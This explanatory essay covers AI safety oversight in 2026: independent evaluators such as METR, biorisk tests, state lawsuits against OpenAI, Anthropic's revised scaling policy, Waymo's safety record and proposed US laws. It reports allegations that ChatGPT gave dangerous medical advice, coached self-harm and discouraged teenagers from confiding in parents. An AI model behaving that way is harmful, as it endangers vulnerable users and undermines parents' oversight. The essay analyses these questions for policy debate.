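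Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient had funded, and later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had also funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected this money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

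METR replies on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from people who work at the leading ones. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't depend on the RAND grant.

METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. But the access may matter more than the money, because an evaluator can do little without the newest models. Even if a donor paid for METR's tokens, METR would still need Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Anthropic model.

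The best evidence for METR's independence is what it has published, since an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written the May review. But neither that review nor the November one forced Anthropic to delay a model, so they don't show what METR would do if its conclusion threatened a launch worth billions of dollars.

Research on pollution audits suggests that such pressures matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to half the factories and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. METR takes no fee from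 Anthropic, which removes one of the pressures in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR.

Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on that business, but unlike METR, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

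METR is also small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes somebody at METR who describes it and similar bodies as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with requests from companies and governments. More evaluators would help, and Olson reports that some people with ties to Washington were thinking of starting their own. But if companies can choose among evaluators, the most lenient may get the most work, as happened in Gujarat.

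Giving an outsider the same access as an employee also gives thieves another target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen an access key for some public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held a company's research secrets would be a more tempting target.

### Biological risk

For biology, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. SecureBio helped create one of the most widely used tests in the field, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. When the test appeared in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

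The result shows that a model can give better troubleshooting advice than most specialists, but not that a beginner who follows the advice could make a virus, which takes equipment, materials and weeks of practical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets of this kind made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their advantage is that anyone can compare the scores over time and between companies.

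A low score on such a test would be reassuring, because a model that knows little virology can't help much. Once models outscore the experts, safety depends on whether beginners can use the models' advice and whether the developer's filters stop them from getting it. SecureBio can judge both better than Anthropic's customers can, but no single score answers either question.

### Suing over the word "safe"

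The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

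The families who have sued OpenAI must connect the chatbot to a particular death or injury. The states are instead relying on consumer-protection law, which lets them argue that OpenAI misled customers about its product. Generally, a state must identify a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the decision to use the product. Details vary by state, and in Iowa the attorney general can obtain a court order or refunds without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on what it said.

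A court will usually ignore vague praise, such as a boast that a product is the best. "Safe for teenagers" is closer to a factual claim, and American regulators have held since the 1970s that a company making such a claim implies that it has good evidence. A state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI had not done the tests needed to support the claim, or had done them and got bad results. Before a trial, the state can demand internal documents, including ones that OpenAI would not show an evaluator.

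The wording of a safety claim affects how easily it can be proved false. OpenAI now describes ChatGPT's protections for teenagers as "designed to reduce" their exposure to self-harm and violence. That is hard to disprove, because a filter that fails half the time still reduces exposure. In August 2025 the company also wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This admission helps OpenAI argue that it warned people, but it also lets the states ask how long the company had known. One risk of these suits is that developers will respond with vaguer assurances and shorter system cards, since it is harder to prove a company wrong when it says little.

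OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading" protections for young people, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It said nearly nine in ten teenagers who used ChatGPT did so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The average is a poor answer to the allegations, which concern heavy users. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends five hours, the average is about 13 minutes.

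Florida had sued in June, before any other state. Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks, and cites chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report. The complaint also names Sam Altman as a defendant and alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance (EPIC).

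Besides penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, some of the eight states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that these are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a similar concern about hacking. A judge can compare an advertisement with a test result, but would struggle to decide whether a model is aligned because, as Cotra points out, researchers have no agreed way to measure alignment.

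The states have so far only made allegations, and OpenAI disputes that its product is unsafe. Similar litigation against Meta began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general and ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement and new protections for children. Only eight attorneys general are suing OpenAI, seven of them Republicans. If this case takes as long, the models in dispute will have been off the market for years when it ends.

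### Promises the company can rewrite

Safety frameworks ought to make a developer's promises easier to check. METR helped develop the idea, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to adopt one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that dropped this promise. Time reported that the company now committed to delay development only if it believed both that it led in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic gave the usual reason for not stopping alone, which is that less careful developers would carry on. It also said that test results often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security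 requirements alone. It replaced the old promise with public goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review. METR's 2026 reviews cover these reports.

Chris Painter, now METR's president, told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were supposed to set off that alarm. A simpler criticism is that a promise to pause matters only when the company would lose something by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was increasing that loss. The company could answer that revising a promise openly is more honest than keeping one it expects to break. That is fair, but the revision also gives the public a reason to put less weight on the company's next promise.

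OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Consumer law is little help here, because a company that announces a policy change has not deceived anyone about it. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company can comply by promising less.

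### Do labels earn the trust they produce?

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI, and experiments suggest that a certificate would make them trust it more. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased people's trust in the systems and willingness to use them, especially where a mistake would be serious. In interviews with 12 other people, they found that a label could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked.

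The study did not test whether people trust a good system more than a bad one with the same label. In a related 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system. When the system explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Audits differ from explanations, but both reassure people who cannot easily check the answer themselves.

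Websites had trust labels long before AI did. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's standards were lax, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a site people already trusted. A rival certifier with stricter rules did better, so the problem was the checking rather than labels in general.

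TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these checks and brought a case against it for deceiving consumers. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

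## How safe is safe enough, and who should decide

Even honest, independent testers can only estimate how much harm a model might do. Somebody still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and whether public fear should count when experts think it is exaggerated. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have argued about these questions since the 1960s, at first mostly over nuclear power.

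### What people tolerate and what they want

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk society accepts. He assumed that a society reaches a roughly optimal balance between an activity's risks and benefits by trial and error. For activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit in money. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also found that tolerated risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

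By Starr's reasoning, a developer should meet a far stricter standard for the risk that its model helps someone start a pandemic than for the risk that it gives a user bad advice about climbing a ladder. The user chose to use the chatbot, but most victims of a pandemic would never have used it.

Inferring acceptable risk from past behaviour is flawed because people often tolerate risks they would not choose. A miner in a town with one employer may go underground every day without thinking the mine is safe enough. Past behaviour also gives little guidance on a new technology. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, noted that surveys were the other way to learn what risks a society will accept.

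In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much safer each would have to be before its risk was acceptable. The respondents saw little relationship between an activity's benefits and its current risk, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They thought most current risks were too high. But they accepted more risk from activities with greater benefits, and they set stricter levels for risks that people had not chosen, could not control or did not know well.

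People do therefore apply a double standard, as Starr claimed, but he was wrong to assume they had approved the existing risks. Fischhoff's method also has a weakness, because people can tell a researcher that everything should be safer without giving anything up.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars show how far good measurements can settle whether a technology is safe enough. The taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%, or about 841 crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar reduction of 81% in a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than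 people* (2026), the institute also reports that crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

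California banned Waymo's cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. The ban does not contradict the crash figures, because those figures exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a useful comparison. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

An average crash rate also leaves out several things that people reasonably care about. It doesn't distinguish between Waymo's passengers, who choose to get in, and a construction worker behind a row of cones, who has no say. It also doesn't show that the cars share software, so they can make the same mistake. When one tired driver misreads a closure, the driver behind will probably notice the closure, but three Waymos made the same mistake at the same place. The average also doesn't show whether the company fixes known faults, and the November incidents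 suggested that its repairs after May had not worked.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it measures the effect of replacing typical traffic. Somebody choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says the data for it are hard to obtain. Injury counts may also be lower partly because driverless cars often travel empty, but airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anybody is inside, fell by 82% too.

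Peng Liu and colleagues found in a 2019 study that Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before they would tolerate them. Measured by injury crashes, Waymo's cars are five to six times as safe as human drivers, which would meet that standard. However, the researchers asked about deaths, and Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for their death rate to be measured reliably. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, at the American average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles.

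General-purpose AI models have no comparable record. A developer can count conversations as Waymo counts miles, but nobody has agreed which outcomes should count as the equivalent of a crash. A wrong answer about a medicine may do nothing, or it may kill someone weeks later without the developer finding out. There is also no obvious human benchmark for a system that writes software, gives legal advice and comforts lonely people. Even for cars, American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo, which discloses its mileage voluntarily, but not for its competitors.

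Waymo uses its own safety framework to judge whether its cars are safe enough before each software release. It doesn't claim that its crash figures establish this. AI developers judge their own models in much the same way, but a state regulator can overrule Waymo.

### A catastrophe estimate against a safety limit

People can only estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no accident record to calculate it from, but their estimates can be compared with limits that regulators already use. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. It normally rules out risks in the top band, which it considers unacceptable, whatever their benefits. A company may run a risk in the middle band in return for a benefit if it has reduced the danger as far as is reasonably practicable. The lowest band holds risks that most people would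 consider trivial. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives rough boundaries between the bands, based on one person's chance of dying in a year.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, roughly the figure Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave in September. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)^10 = 0.9, so p is about 1%. Since everyone would die, each person's risk is also about 1% a year.

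| Yearly risk of death | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | A 10% chance over ten years that AI kills everyone |
| 1 in 1,000 | HSE's limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable risk |

Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is about 100 times the British limit for the public. HSE puts a person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so by this estimate AI would be about as dangerous to the average person as all other causes of death combined.

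The comparison is imperfect, mainly because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, whereas an engineer can estimate the risk from a chemical plant using the failure rates of valves and pumps. Still, a sceptic who thinks AI development meets the British standard must put the chance of extinction over ten years below 0.1%, because that figure is right at the limit.

Hubinger's estimate also covers everything that every company might build in a decade, whereas a regulator usually judges one plant or one product. A single model would account for only part of the risk, so if each developer argued that its own model added very little, every model could pass while the total risk remained far above the limit.

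In another respect the limit is too lenient, because it was designed for risks to individuals rather than for the death of everyone at once. For a major industrial site, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this to larger accidents by halving the permitted frequency each time the number of deaths doubled. For eight billion deaths, that rule would set the limit at about one in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that any powerful technology met that standard. HSE derived the original criterion from the industrial installations at Canvey Island and warned that it might not suit very different hazards.

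HSE treats these numbers as guidelines and writes that they "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) argues that engineers also misuse the limits. The calculation can't settle whether to release a particular model, but a developer whose senior staff give estimates this high should have to explain why AI should be held to a much weaker standard.

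HSE's approach to the middle band would be easier to apply. Under its guidance for inspectors, companies were supposed to ask what more they could do to reduce a risk and why they had not done it. A company could reject a precaution only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could answer both questions in a system card without knowing the probability of extinction. For example, it might have to explain why it released a model before an outside team had finished testing it.

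### Mistaken fears and neglected values

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case for relying on experts, in books including *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. A government that follows such fears will spend too much on vivid but unlikely dangers, leaving too little for common, dull ones.

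Fear can also push people towards greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result. Sunstein proposes that expert officials compare the costs and benefits of each precaution, including the new risks it creates. For AI, this might mean spending less on addressing a model's alarming remarks in a test and more on addressing ordinary fraud, if fraud turned out to do more harm.

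Paul Slovic argues that experts' measurements of risk also contain values. His example is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners. The first measure tracks the deaths involved in producing the coal the country wanted, while the second tracks the danger to individual miners. Expertise cannot establish which measure is correct, because the choice depends on whose risk matters. An AI developer faces a similar choice between counting harm per million conversations and harm per thousand vulnerable users.

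In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others directly attacked Sunstein. They argued that disagreements about risk often come from different ideas of a good society, and that Sunstein's method dismisses these as mistakes. People who admire private enterprise, for example, tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while those who distrust it tend to believe that it is. Sunstein replied that many fears are simply factual errors, and that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to those errors.

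HSE's experience with gas shows that this distinction can work. In the late 1990s, the risk to the British public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. Yet people remained concerned because unscrupulous landlords were saving money by skipping cheap safety checks on heaters, endangering tenants who were often young and had little control over the risk. The public objected to this conduct and had not misjudged the average risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

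Kahan's research also shows why public perception is a poor measure of actual danger. In a 2012 study, he and his colleagues found that Americans with the most scientific knowledge were the most culturally divided over climate change. If people's values affect which facts they accept, then whether most people fear a model is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The growing gap between Democrats and Republicans over AI suggests that the same thing is happening with AI.

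Sunstein's argument is strongest where experts have measured a hazard well, as they have with cars on city streets. It is much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because well-informed people disagree enormously about its probability and many of them work for AI companies. Someone would have to choose which experts to defer to, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

Another objection to letting perceived risk count directly is that it would reward companies for changing perceptions instead of models. A developer could win approval with a good advertising campaign, and a competitor could delay approval by frightening people. HSE's withdrawn guidance included "public outcry" and loss of confidence in the regulator among the concerns its inspectors might weigh. These are real harms, but an official who weighs them too heavily gives everyone with an interest in the decision a reason to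 produce an outcry.

A better rule is to use evidence to estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, and to let the public influence which harms matter most, what benefits would justify them and who may be put at risk. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* similarly recommends analysing costs and benefits while taking "explicit steps to involve the public". The two tasks cannot be fully separated, because deciding what to test already reflects somebody's view of what matters, which is a reason to consult people before the tests as well as after them.

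### Consent and the trade-offs people accept

A stricter view holds that nobody should impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it. On this view, Starr's double standard reflects a moral principle rather than a quirk of psychology. The view also fits the case of the construction workers on Highway 101. But if every exposed person had a veto, somebody would always refuse, and nobody could build a road or run a power station. Refusing a new medicine or a safer car also imposes risks on others.

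In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from roads, and courts can make a careless driver pay damages. AI fits this standard less well. A farmer in Malawi would share the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic with the shareholders of an American developer, but would receive far less of the profit and have no vote on the rules.

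Research on specific uses of AI suggests that the public can make more careful judgements than general polls about fear reveal. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans about a chatbot that answers legal questions and an AI system that proposes settlements to disputes in place of a human judge. Respondents identified a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. Somebody might welcome cheap legal advice, for instance, but worry that biased software would treat some people unfairly. Even a chatbot that people choose freely can affect people who did not choose it, because an opponent in court may use AI without the other side's agreement.

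Kieslich and colleagues describe an earlier German study, led by Philipp Brauner, that asked people about 71 uses of AI. Respondents saw deciding legal cases as high-risk and of little benefit to society. When judging a use's overall value, they gave more weight to its benefits than to its risks. This fits Fischhoff's finding that people accept more risk for a larger benefit. A developer that wants consent therefore has to show people what they would gain, as well as tell them that the danger is small.

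These studies are limited because a legal chatbot is much easier to imagine than a model that might escape human control. They still weaken the claim that ordinary people cannot weigh AI's risks. Kieslich and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks, so knowledge does not guarantee better judgement. They point out that European law leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies themselves, and neither European nor German law requires anyone to consult the public about it.

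### The victims of delay

Withholding a useful technology can also kill people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had about 1,020 injury crashes instead of roughly 180. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people hurt by a driverless car can complain to a regulator, while the people spared in the other 840 crashes will never know to write in support of the cars.

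Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound if the cars really are safer at the start.

People disagree about whether that condition holds for powerful AI models. A model that helps scientists find a treatment six months sooner could save many lives, and security specialists argued in June that taking Claude Fable 5 offline left defenders worse off. Those losses should count, but they usually grow with the length of the delay. A government can end a delay that does too much harm, but it cannot reverse an extinction or recall a downloadable model after somebody has used it to make a weapon. The argument against delay is therefore convincing when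 the risks are ordinary harms that users and regulators can detect and correct, and much weaker when the harms are irreversible.

It also matters how a delay is used. Outside testers who examine a model for six months may learn whether it is safe, but nobody learns anything if it sits unused for that time. California's ban on Waymo was well designed in this respect because the company kept its city service and could return to the freeways by showing it had fixed the problem.

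### From opinion to law

California could restrict Waymo within days because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate. The US government had no comparable power over AI models in June, so it used export controls against Fable 5. A new law became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They will take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

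The election result did not clearly show what voters thought about dangerous models. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and those backed by the industry did poorly. An election combines hundreds of issues in one choice, so someone who voted Democratic because of grocery prices has consented only very indirectly to an AI policy.

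By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most powerful models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The polls described earlier suggest that most Americans would approve of that power.

| Proposal | Distinctive terms |
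|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

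The MONITOR Act would make the largest change to who decides, because developers would need permission before release instead of waiting to see whether the government objected. Releases would also be delayed whenever officials were slow or undecided. The FRONTIER Act would let officials block models but set no binding standard for doing so, so companies might again have to guess what would satisfy the government, as Anthropic did in June. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI, taking the decision away from both developers and regulators.

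Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. President Trump would also have to sign any of these bills unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto, and his executive order in June explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.
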